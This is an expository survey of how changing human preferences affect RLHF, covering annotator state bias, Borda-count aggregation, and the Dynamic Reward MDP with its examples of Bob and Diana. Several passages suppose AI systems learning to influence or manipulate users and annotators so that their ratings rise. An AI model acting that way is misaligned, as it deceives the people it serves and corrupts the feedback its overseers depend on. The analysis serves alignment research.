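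Purely random inconsistency should not push verdicts in one direction. But the ratio measures variation across different prompts on the same topic, and those prompts can differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who separates mild questions about hacking from dangerous ones will get a higher ratio than one who condemns the whole topic. Filtering by this ratio may therefore select stricter annotators as well as more stable ones.

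The simulation behind the result adds to this doubt. For each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. Small panels disagree by chance, so a fair test would also count how many verdicts change when half the annotators are dropped at random. The finding shows that the choice of annotators can decide what a reward model learns about harm, but not that the annotators kept after filtering have more genuine preferences. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve the resulting model.

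### What one score learns from several states

Whatever causes the variation, a standard reward model has to summarise it in one score per response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write down what happens when the same annotator judges in different states. In each state s, the Bradley-Terry model applies with that state's own scores. The data then contain the average of the resulting probabilities:

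P(A preferred to B) = average over states s of σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

The reward model fits one score gap to this average, which is log(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose an annotator's gap between A and B is +2 when rested, because A is more thorough, and −1 when tired, because A is also longer. Rested, they choose A 88% of the time. Tired, they choose it 27% of the time. The table shows what the reward model learns as the share of tired labels grows:

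| Share of tired labels | A wins | Learned gap | Average of the two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 48% | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 39% | −0.44 | −0.40 |
| 100% | 27% | −1.00 | −1.00 |

When each state supplies half the labels, the learned gap is 0.30, which matches neither state and is below their average of 0.50. It is lower because the logistic function flattens out at large gaps, so a strong preference adds less to the win rate than its size would suggest. At 65% tired labels, the learned gap ranks B above A, while the average still ranks A above B. At 80%, both rank B above A, although only the work schedule has changed and the annotator's preferences in each state are the same as before.

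Optimisation then magnifies the difference. If A and B start out equally likely and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the trained policy gives A about 95% of the time when half the labels come from tired annotators, and about 1% of the time when 80% do.

Random errors, by contrast, weaken the signal without reversing it, given enough data and as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. If a share s of labels is flipped at random, a true win rate of p becomes (1 − s)p + s(1 − p), which is still above one half if p is. With 20% of labels flipped, a win rate of 73% falls to 64% and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.57, but A still scores higher.

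Wu's third experiment fits this pattern. Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels, then measured how often they picked the preferred response in untouched test pairs. For the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% reduced it by 4.5 points. The average score margin fell much faster, halving when 16% of labels were flipped for the small model and 33% for the larger one, which had 2 billion parameters.

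Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy, so they could miss a serious loss of signal. Wu also used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the selected responses with the model trained on clean labels. When 50% of the labels were flipped, the selected responses were no better than random ones, yet the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of responses per prompt increased.

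The damage depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while flipping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. If a passing mood mostly decides close calls, random flips understate the damage. However, Wu's evidence that close calls are the easiest to overturn comes from language-model judges, and the experiment doesn't estimate how many real labels are wrong.

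Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that sustained stress or repeated exposure to distressing material leads annotators to systematically favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If 20% of labels come from annotators affected in this way, and they are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, its overall win rate rises by three points. For two replies that would otherwise tie, the learned reward gap is then about 0.12. At β = 0.1, the policy would choose the comforting reply 77% of the time.

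Hiring more annotators under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because state effects cancel out only if they are independent across people and over time, and centred on a stable preference. If annotators work in groups of 200 and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 of them provide about as much information as 48 annotators whose errors are independent.

These numbers are all illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but present no evidence that the effect has occurred in RLHF. The reports of psychological strain behind their hypothesis come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the two authors acknowledge that direct evidence about people who rank chatbot responses is limited.

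Their audit would check whether annotators' preferences drift within a work session or over longer periods, after accounting for changes in the prompts, the model and the instructions. Stable preferences would then count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis most directly predicts that annotators favor validating replies more strongly the more distressing content they have seen. Testing this requires their work histories, which companies hold. Outsiders can test whether public models are unusually comforting when users are in distress, but this wouldn't show that the annotators' state was the cause, because a company might have trained its model to behave that way on purpose.

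### Preference learning as a vote among states

With more than two responses, mixing states has a further consequence. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as their identity or the day of the week. They prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks responses by their Borda count:

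BC(a) = average over responses b of P(a preferred to b)

A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives. Suppose Alice labels three responses to her request for fast food. She feels determined when she gives 60% of her labels, and prefers a refusal, then a small portion, then a large one. When she gives the other 40%, she feels worn down and prefers the small portion, then the large one, then a refusal. Assume she answers without error in each state.

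Alice chooses the refusal over the small portion in 60% of comparisons and over the large portion in 60%, so the refusal's win rates add up to 1.2. She chooses the small portion over the refusal in 40% and over the large portion in 100%, so the small portion's win rates add up to 1.4. The reward model therefore ranks the small portion first, even though Alice usually chooses the refusal over either alternative.

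A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head, and a Borda count does not always rank it first. Here the result may be a sensible compromise, because the small portion is never Alice's last choice. But nobody chose the compromise deliberately, and it depends on the large portion being in the data. If that option is removed, the refusal comes first.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is equally likely to appear, and that the reward model is flexible enough to assign any scores. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting rules in machine learning, repeats another caution from earlier work by Dai and Fleisig. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, and the model changes while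 developers collect the data.

A Borda count also loses information about how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from wealthy families. Most would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to prefer answers that leave it out, although it matters enormously to the few who need it. The same could happen within one person. If Alice wants quick replies four days in five and urgently needs a careful one on the other day, the comparisons record how often she needs care but not how badly.

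Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the loss is harmless when hidden context affects every response's value in the same random way, because the learned ranking then agrees with the ranking by average value. Tiredness probably breaks this condition, since it changes the value of long answers more than that of short ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

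They tested the effect on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is the instruction to judge helpfulness in one half of the data and harmlessness in the other. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer for 4% of these prompts, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The combined model was trained without a record of which question each annotator had answered, so its scores blended two standards that conflict on these prompts.

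### Whether the model changes its annotators

Annotators' judgements can vary even if the policy never alters their preferences, because tiredness, wording and random error all affect labels. The concern about Alice's assistant was that training might reward it for changing her. None of these experiments tested whether a model's outputs cause lasting change in the people who judge them.

Shankar and colleagues come closest to showing that a model's outputs have a lasting effect on annotators' judgements, because reading the outputs prompted participants to revise their criteria. But the sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes, with no later follow-up, and no comparison group read outputs from a different model. The participants might have reached the same criteria whatever they had read, or returned to their old criteria a week later.

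Wu cites earlier experiments in which telling people they had given a different answer had longer-lasting effects. People who defended a face they had not chosen tended to favour it in later choices, and people who defended reversed versions of their political answers shifted their voting intentions. This makes lasting influence on annotators plausible, though reading a chatbot's responses is a different process from being misled about one's own answers.

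A direct test would be to randomly assign annotators to judge the outputs of one of two policies for several weeks, for example one that flatters users and one that doesn't. Both groups would also judge the same set of other responses before they started, when they finished and a month later. If the groups' judgements diverged and still differed a month later, the policies would be the cause. Giving both groups the same factual information before the last round would help distinguish changed beliefs from changed preferences.

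Existing datasets can't replace such an experiment, because the policy, prompts, instructions and workforce often change together. The result matters most when developers collect labels repeatedly. If outputs have no lasting effect on annotators, fresh labels correct for changes in judgement that the policy didn't cause. Otherwise, each new round of labels partly carries the previous policy's influence, and the reward model learns to favour outputs that reflect that influence.

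## A formal model of a person whose judgements change

If a policy can change the people who judge it, a mathematical model of training has to include those people in what the policy acts on. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. It does not represent the people separately. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), in which a person's reward function can change and the AI's actions can affect how it changes.

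In the main example, an AI system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he keeps or returns to his original outlook.

### The parts of the model

A DR-MDP has five parts:

| Part | What it contains | In Bob's case |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | Situations outside the person, such as the conversation so far | A single state that never changes |
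| Cognitive states (Θ) | The conditions of the person that affect their evaluations | Natural and influenced |
| Actions (A) | What the AI can do at each step | Show conspiracy theories (influence) or do nothing (inaction) |
| Transitions (T) | The probability of each next state and next cognitive state | Influence leads to influenced Bob, inaction to natural Bob |
| Reward functions (R) | One function for each cognitive state, which scores every step | Two functions, with two scores each |

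The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, given their current states s and θ and the AI's action a. A single rule covers both because one action can change the world and the person together.

The cognitive state can also be a number instead of one of two conditions. In one cooking game, a robot helps a human player, who can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups on plates. The player's θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much they like handling onions compared with plates. Each onion moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0, because doing a task makes the player enjoy it more. A player who starts at 0, caring only about plates, reaches 0.5 after one onion and 0.75 after two. If the robot blocks the plates, the player turns to onions to keep the score up and comes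 to prefer them.

Bob's two reward functions are simpler:

| | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies to every step, including steps when Bob is in the other cognitive state. Natural Bob doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy theories, even at times when he would be a conspiracy theorist and enjoy them. Influenced Bob wants to see them even at times when he no longer believes them. Carroll and colleagues made up numbers that a person in each state might plausibly report.

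### When no policy suits every judgement

Write R(t, θ) for the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to step t. Over a horizon of H steps, the value of a policy π by the standards of θ is

V(π, θ) = expected value of R(0, θ) + R(1, θ) + … + R(H − 1, θ)

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher value under θ. A cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy has some chance of bringing it about. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable cognitive state.

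Bob's case is normatively ambiguous. Over three steps, natural Bob scores constant inaction at 30 and constant influence at −300, while influenced Bob scores them at −300 and 300. The single best course of action is constant inaction for natural Bob and constant influence for influenced Bob.

Different scores don't always produce ambiguity. If influenced Bob disliked conspiracy theories less than natural Bob does but still preferred to be left alone, inaction would be best by both standards, and the designer would have no conflict to resolve, at least between these two judgements.

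Carroll and colleagues use a second example to test the intuition that, when the judgements conflict, natural Bob's should prevail because the AI produced the other one. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana gives being left alone a score of 10 and a nudge −100. A nudge makes her energised, and energised Diana gives a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Many people would side with energised Diana, although others would consider the nudges paternalistic.

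Carroll and colleagues call the two examples mathematically indistinguishable, because relabelling the states and actions turns one into the other. A rule that uses only the five parts of the model must therefore treat them alike. It can either protect Bob from conspiracy theories and leave Diana on the couch, or get Diana moving and turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

One reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, such as whether the person was deceived, and that a complete model would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on this incompleteness, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant from people as scores. The argument shows that the right answer for Bob or Diana, if there is one, depends on information that the scores and transitions don't contain.

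The same difficulty arises with real people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants who based their moral decisions on fewer features of the scenarios in later sessions. An AI system should arguably keep to their earlier preferences if they were no longer considering all the information, but follow the later ones if they had been working out what mattered to them. Their choices alone could fit either explanation.

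### Five objectives that differ in whose judgement counts

A history of the interaction lists the state, cognitive state and action at every step. Training needs one total score for each possible history, so someone has to decide whose scores count. An objective is a rule U that assigns each history its total, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total.

Let θ_t be the person's cognitive state at step t, where θ_0 is their state at the start and θ_H is their state after the last step. The symbol Σ means a sum over steps 0 to H − 1.

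| Objective | What the policy maximises (in expectation) | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R(t, θ_0) | The person at the start |
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t, θ_t) | The person at each step |
| Final reward | Σ R(t, θ_H) | The person at the end |
| Myopic reward | R(t, θ_t) for the next step only | The person now |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t, θ_P) | The person in one chosen state, θ_P |

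Carroll and colleagues compare these five objectives and three others, which use the inaction policy as a baseline. Each of the five has some appeal. Real-time reward, for instance, lets people judge each moment as they live through it, while final reward assumes that people judge best in hindsight.

The results differ sharply for Bob. Suppose he starts in his natural state and the interaction lasts three steps:

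| Objective | Constant influence | Constant inaction | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Inaction |
| Real-time reward | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Influence |
| Final reward | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Influence |
| Myopic reward (first step) | −100 | 10 | Inaction |
| Privileged reward, natural Bob chosen | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Inaction |
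| Privileged reward, influenced Bob chosen | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Influence |

Under initial reward, natural Bob judges all three steps in both columns. With constant influence, Bob would be a conspiracy theorist by the second step and would enjoy the material, but his enjoyment is not counted. Natural Bob objects to every step, so the total is −300, compared with 30 for leaving him alone.

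Under real-time reward, Bob judges each step as he is at that step. He is still natural when the system first shows him a conspiracy theory, so that step scores −100. He is a conspiracy theorist for the next two, which score 100 each. Influence therefore scores higher than inaction only if the interaction lasts at least three steps, since over two steps influence totals 0 and inaction totals 20. Carroll and colleagues give the same threshold in their main text, but one of their appendix tables puts it at two steps for Bob, which doesn't match the arithmetic.

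Under final reward, Bob's judgement at the end of the interaction applies to every step. Constant influence leaves him a conspiracy theorist who scores all three steps at 100, including the one he objected to at the time. The initial penalty disappears, so influence beats inaction even in a one-step interaction, by 100 to 10. Constant inaction scores 30 because Bob is still natural at the end and approves of each step. The two scores in this row therefore come from different versions of Bob, and in choosing between them the policy partly chooses which version does the scoring.

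Myopic reward counts only the next step, evaluated by Bob's current reward function. Natural Bob assigns 10 to inaction and −100 to influence, and inaction leaves him natural, so the policy chooses inaction at every step. This protection depends on Bob's initial state. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, he would assign 100 to influence and −100 to inaction, and the policy would choose influence at every step. The result under initial reward would also reverse, because the initial reward function would then be that of influenced Bob.

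Privileged reward doesn't depend on the state Bob starts in, because the designer chooses the judge. Choosing natural Bob gives the same totals as initial reward does here, and choosing influenced Bob reverses the result. The designer can also choose a state that no policy could bring about, such as that of Firth's omniscient observer.

Under each of the four summed objectives, no mixture of the two actions beats the better constant policy. The disagreements in the table come entirely from the choice of judge, since Bob's scores and the way he changes are the same in every row.

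### Why adding the cognitive state to the environment doesn't settle the matter

Rewards in an ordinary MDP can already depend on the state of the world. A sceptic might therefore say that Bob's outlook is just another fact about the world, which the designer should add to the state. One fixed reward function could then give different scores to natural and influenced Bob, without a new kind of model.

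Adding Bob's outlook to the state doesn't determine which score the designer should use for a step that changes his outlook. When the system first shows natural Bob a conspiracy theory, he is natural before the step and influenced after it. Natural Bob scores the step −100 and influenced Bob scores it 100, but the fixed reward function needs one number. If the designer always uses the state before the step, the result is real-time reward, and constant influence totals 100 over three steps. If the designer always uses the state after the step, constant influence totals 300 and is worthwhile from the first step.

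Carroll and colleagues reply to the sceptic that enlarging the MDP does not settle which state's judgement should count. If the enlarged MDP implies that each step should be scored by the person's current state, it uses real-time reward, which needs a defence like any other objective. If it leaves the scoring open, the question remains. They also argue that a DR-MDP makes the question easier to discuss, because it separates the state a person is in from the state whose judgement counts. Someone who is not being manipulated may strongly object to a future in which they are manipulated and happy about it, and a reward that uses only the person's state at the time leaves out that objection.

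But the sceptic is right about the mathematics. Every DR-MDP with a chosen objective U has an equivalent ordinary MDP, by the reduction theorem described in the discussion of Alice. The ordinary MDP's state records the full history, and its only reward comes at the last step.

In the three-step example with Bob, a record of three influence actions ends with a reward of −300 if U is initial reward, 100 if it is real-time reward and 300 if it is final reward. These three choices of U give three ordinary MDPs with the same states, actions and transitions, each with one fixed reward function. Someone must decide whose judgement counts before the problem can be reduced to an ordinary MDP.

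Some objectives don't need the full history. Real-time reward needs only the current cognitive state, and initial reward also needs the starting one. Final reward needs more memory, because nobody can score the first step until Bob's last cognitive state is known. Carroll and colleagues leave open which objectives in general don't need the full history.

A DR-MDP therefore can't describe any optimal behaviour that an ordinary MDP can't. Its advantage is that the designer has to state a choice that an ordinary reward function leaves implicit.

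### What the model assumes

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function and how the person's cognitive state changes. They sketch a way to learn both by grouping people who are in the same cognitive state, fitting one reward function to each group, and estimating the transitions between states from records of interactions. This requires that different people can share a cognitive state, that their states change in the same way, and that someone can observe which state each person is in. The last condition is hard to meet because annotators' changes of preference are difficult to distinguish from tiredness, wording effects and random error.

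They argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because Bob's two judgements conflict even when the designer knows everything about him. This defends the conceptual point well, but it doesn't help predict how often real assistants face such conflicts or how large the conflicts are. The examples are small and invented, and they prove only that an objective can fail in a particular way.

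The reward functions also can't score a change of cognitive state itself. Natural Bob can object to seeing conspiracy theories, but the model can't represent his objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist. This makes no difference in his case, because the two always occur together, but it would matter for someone who enjoys a persuasive film and would hate to be converted by it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes a related criticism further and argues that preferences have layers, which differ in time horizon and level of abstraction. A person can hold a long-term commitment and a conflicting impulse at the same time, but a DR-MDP gives each cognitive state only one reward function, which assumes that the person has already weighed the two against each other.

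The model covers one person, although Carroll and colleagues expect it could represent the changing preferences of a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how, in populations, the strength of alignment interacts with social networks, differences between people and changes in their environment.

Four of the five objectives add up scores over time, and philosophers have disputed whether such a sum measures how well a life goes. Carroll and colleagues cite James Griffin, who criticised this "totting-up" approach in 1986, and Connie Rosati's account of the view that the story of a life contributes to well-being in its own right. Three years of growing contentment and three years of decline have the same total if the yearly scores are the same but in reverse order. The general definition of an objective allows rules that depend on the order, but none of the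 objectives Carroll and colleagues compare does.

Real-time and final reward also require scores from different cognitive states to be on the same scale. The comparisons used in RLHF can't establish that they are. In the Bradley-Terry model, choice probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 100 from both of influenced Bob's scores would leave all his predicted choices the same. He would then score inaction −200 and influence 0. But over three steps, constant influence would total −100 under real-time reward and 0 under final reward, so inaction, with a total of 30, would win under both. Initial, myopic and privileged reward don't have this problem with Bob, because they never weigh natural Bob's scores against influenced Bob's.

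A defender of real-time reward could say that if the scores are correct and comparable, influencing Bob is the best policy. If natural Bob objected strongly enough to a future as a conspiracy theorist, he would give the first step a much lower score. A score below −170 would make inaction the better policy over three steps, and a score below −8,900 would do so over 100 steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that this amounts to strategic voting. Influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, natural Bob could lower his again, and the process would never settle.

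They also construct a case in which real-time reward goes against the person's judgement in both cognitive states. The person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in state A, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in state B. Influence leads to state B and inaction leads to state A. The person prefers inaction in either state, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. But over three steps from state A, constant inaction totals 15 under real-time reward, while two steps of influence followed by one of inaction total 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

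The policy influences the person because scores are higher in state B, even though the person would always rather it didn't. Someone who cares only about the quality of experience could still defend the policy if a score of 20 in state B really means a better experience than a score of 5 in state A. Carroll and colleagues would instead respect the person's autonomy, since the person is against the influence in both states.

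## Which state of the person RLHF optimises for

Developers who use RLHF normally determine whose judgement counts by how they collect judgements and train on them, rather than by choosing one of the five objectives. Carroll and colleagues work out which objective each form of RLHF most resembles. They call the comparisons informal because the match depends on what counts as a step, when people judge, and whether they judge their own interaction or someone else's.

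### From labels to an objective

The comparisons rest on Carroll and colleagues' Claim 2, which concerns a reward model with no variable for the cognitive state. Under three assumptions, such a model still learns the scores of some cognitive state θ, and how the developer collected the labels determines which one. Maximising the sum of the learned scores then means maximising the sum of that state's scores. The policy should also treat new users as it would if the developer had modelled cognitive states explicitly.

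The assumptions are:

1. The state reveals the cognitive state. What the system observes, such as the conversation so far, is enough to work out the θ of the person giving feedback.
2. People share the same dynamics. Two people in the same situation and cognitive state have the same chances of changing in response to an action.
3. Training covers the cases. It includes the situations and cognitive states in which new users may start, and the learned scores are accurate there.

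If influenced Bob always mentions a conspiracy theory in his messages, the reward model can use them to score his steps differently from natural Bob's. The policy doesn't need to identify the person it is interacting with because the dynamics are shared, and coverage lets it handle people who did not appear in training.

The informal proof assumes that people score each step directly. This is a simplification, since comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores. The proof covers three cases, but others are possible.

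In Case 1, the person judges each step in their state at the time. If Bob scores three steps of conspiracy theories as they happen, maximising the sum of his scores means optimising real-time reward. Nobody asks natural Bob to score the second and third steps, so the reward model never learns how he would have scored them.

In Case 2, the scores for the whole history come from one of Bob's states, and the history determines which one. The result is final reward if Bob scores everything at the end, and initial reward if the scores come from his starting outlook.

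In Case 3, the same state judges every history, whatever happens in it. The result is privileged reward.

Under final reward, the score of Bob's first step depends on his last cognitive state, so the reward model has to score whole histories. A chatbot's reward model takes a whole response as input, but usually not the rest of the conversation.

### How well the assumptions hold

Carroll and colleagues find the first assumption fairly reasonable for recommender systems, which hold long records of each user's likes and comments. A short conversation provides less information about the user. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) tests PUMA, a system that tracks a user's motivational state during a dialogue. PUMA predicted the next state correctly 61% of the time in the opening turns and 76% after turn 10.

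The second assumption is hard to separate from the first. Given the same reassurance, one of two equally worried patients may calm down while the other grows suspicious. A modeller can keep the assumption of shared dynamics by including a tendency to suspicion in θ, but that tendency must then be inferable from the conversation too.

Coverage is difficult because conversations with real people are expensive, so developers often train with a language model playing the user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such simulated users differ from real ones on a benchmark where an agent talks to a user and operates software tools. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the user. With two smaller pretrained models as users, its success rate was about 15 or 16 percentage points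 lower than with real users. With simulators trained to play users, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

These gaps are in task success, so they don't measure how accurately simulators reproduce the way people change their minds, which Claim 2 depends on. But they do show that a policy can train with many simulated users and still be poorly prepared for real ones.

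### Two readings of standard RLHF

Carroll and colleagues list the standard method for language models, as used for InstructGPT, under both final reward and myopic reward, depending on what they count as a step.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is a step, the annotator's cognitive state can change as they read, and they judge the whole response from the state they end up in. This resembles final reward. A response can then score well if it persuades the annotator by its last line, even if they would have rejected it from the state they started in.

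Carroll and colleagues say that this reading somewhat stretches the idea of preference change, because it treats every extra token as a chance to change the annotator's preferences. The reading also requires annotators to return to a common starting state before each response, perhaps with the help of their guidelines. In Shankar and colleagues' study of criteria drift, participants carried new criteria from one output to the next, which is evidence against such a reset.

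Side-by-side comparison also departs from final reward, which scores each response as the person would after reading only that response. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at least four responses to the same prompt, so they could read all of them before deciding. Suppose one reply warns about a drug's side effects and another calls the drug harmless. Someone who read only the reassuring reply might give it 9 out of 10, and someone who read only the warning might give that 7, so final reward would favour the reassuring reply. A contractor who has read both knows about the side effects and might give the reassuring reply 3. Comparison therefore offers some protection that final reward lacks, but only when one response supplies what another leaves out.

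Carroll and colleagues match RLHF to final reward, provided that people see clips as long as the full horizon. The original RLHF experiments by Christiano and colleagues fit final reward less well, because people saw only short fragments of much longer runs.

If a step is instead a conversation turn, each reply is a single action. Standard training resembles using a myopic reward, because it maximises the score of the next reply and ignores later ones. In a long conversation, the policy then chooses each reply as if it were the last.

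*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF in the same way. It argues that rewarding single turns does little to encourage a model to ask what the user wants, because a direct answer looks more helpful at that moment. Its document-editing experiments compared rewards for the immediate response with rewards that also counted one to three simulated future turns. Counting more future turns generally improved both performance and efficiency, so the short horizon in the turn reading affects what a model learns to do.

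### Whether two readings are a flaw

The developer collects the same labels and runs the same training whether we treat each token or each turn as a step. Only the description of the method changes, though a critic could object that a classification is of little use if it places one method under two objectives. Turn steps can represent a change of mind only between replies, so representing one in the middle of a reply requires token steps.

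The readings can nevertheless lead to opposite predictions. In a one-step interaction with natural Bob, myopic reward favours inaction, while final reward favours influence. The horizon is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether Bob judges before or after the system has influenced him.

Carroll and colleagues write that, under the turn reading, the learned scores could belong to θ_0 or θ_1, depending on how one models the feedback. Annotators judge a reply after reading it, so θ_1 seems the better choice, and it makes the two readings agree. With that choice, standard RLHF optimises for someone who has just read the reply and does not account for anything that happens to them afterwards.

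The two readings therefore come mostly from the choice of step. That choice becomes misleading if someone takes "myopic" to mean that the reply can't have affected its judge. How often replies do affect their judges is an empirical question. If reading a reply barely changes how people judge it, θ_0 and θ_1 give nearly the same score, so it hardly matters which is used.

Training algorithms raise the separate question of which unit of a conversation, such as a turn or a token, should get credit for a good result. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives an example from maths tutoring in which rewards for whole turns consistently ranked the first reply highest from the twentieth training step, while rewards for identical tokens fluctuated between steps. This is a practical reason to train on turns, but it doesn't identify when a person's preferences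 change.

### Annotators outside the conversation

Both readings describe the annotator, who often isn't the user. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, were contractors. If a contractor rates a transcript in which the assistant soothes Alice's worries about her health, the score reflects the contractor's state, and Alice's state is part of the text being rated.

This violates the first assumption of Claim 2, because the transcript may contain a lot of information about Alice but contains almost none about the contractor. Carroll and colleagues suggest the weaker assumption that every annotator starts in the same state. Training can then still find the policy with the highest average score without observing how each annotator changes.

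It also changes the system's direct incentive, which is now to win over the annotator. This may turn into an incentive to influence the person in the conversation, for example if annotators approve of transcripts in which the user ends up content, but Carroll and colleagues leave that connection to future work. Whether training serves Alice's earlier, current or later self has no direct answer in this set-up, because she doesn't judge anything in any of those states.

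### Training over whole conversations

The remaining readings involve rewards from many turns. Carroll and colleagues illustrate initial reward with a therapy chatbot for a user named Charlie. A developer learns a reward model from Charlie's current preferences, then trains the chatbot in long simulated conversations to maximise the total score from that fixed model.

If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he gives his feedback, the chatbot may learn to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. A simulated Charlie may change his mind halfway through a training conversation, but the score for challenging him still reflects what Charlie thought when he gave the feedback. Alice's soothing assistant instead learned to maximise her future satisfaction, which is closer to real-time or final reward.

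Charlie's case depends on his preferences staying the same while the developer learns them. This is plausible if a program asks him questions beforehand, but less so if he spends weeks rating a chatbot that may be changing him. Carroll and colleagues place inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, in the same category, as long as demonstrating the behaviour doesn't change the person.

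If users rate each reply as they receive it and training maximises the total rating over the conversation, the objective resembles real-time reward. Each rating reflects the user's state at that turn, and an early reply can earn credit for raising later ratings. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they didn't know of this being common for chatbots. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already maximise clicks and other engagement in a similar way.

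If users rate only the completed conversation, the objective resembles final reward with turns as steps. The table sets out all these readings:

| Form of training | Step | Time of judgement | Horizon | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, token reading | One token | After reading the response | One response | Final reward |
| Standard RLHF, turn reading | One reply | At that reply | One reply | Myopic reward |
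| Reward learned first, then long simulated conversations | One turn | Before the conversations | Whole conversation | Initial reward |
| Users rate every reply | One turn | At every turn | Whole conversation | Real-time reward |
| Users rate the conversation once | One turn | At the end | Whole conversation | Final reward |
| Labels from many unrecorded states | Any | Many different times | Any | Privileged reward |

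A system can optimise over a longer horizon than the single choice it makes at each step. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender system that picks one video at a time but predicts how long the user will watch during the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It recommends the video with the highest prediction, records what users do, and refits its predictions to the new records. Those records include the effects of the improved recommendations that came later in each session. Repeating the cycle therefore works like reinforcement learning over whole sessions, if the predictions are accurate enough and users' behaviour doesn't shift for other reasons.

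The same reasoning applies to chatbots. A rating of one reply reflects a short period, but a record of whether the user returned the next day also reflects the rest of the conversation before then. Training on that record can reward long-term effects even if the algorithm optimises one reply at a time.

### Labels from many states

When the three assumptions fail, the reward model can't separate labels by whose state produced them, so it learns a mixture of states and usually of people. Carroll and colleagues treat any fixed mixture as a form of privileged reward. The θ used to evaluate every step may then be a state that no person has ever been in.

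In this case, nobody deliberately chose which of a person's selves to privilege. The weights depend on who happened to label which responses and when. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance between those selves, and that the tidier readings in the table are probably favourable to current methods.

Calling a reward function privileged adds no information if θ need not belong to anyone, because any fixed reward function then counts as the judgement of some θ. The other four categories are more informative because each identifies a real person at a particular time. To justify using one of them, a developer would have to know how the preference data was collected, since the finished reward model doesn't contain that information.

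### Training on users' reactions and messages

Developers have since tried several set-ups that were hypothetical in 2024. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) trained a reward model on heart-shaped "Love" reactions from users of Meta's AI chatbot. The model used the latest prompt, the response and up to ten turns of history to predict whether the response would receive a heart. The training data contained a million examples.

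The user judges each reply after reading it, and training maximises the predicted reaction to that reply alone, so this setup is closest to myopic reward with θ_1 as the judge. Unlike in InstructGPT, the judge is the person having the conversation, and the conversation history gives the reward model more information about the user's state.

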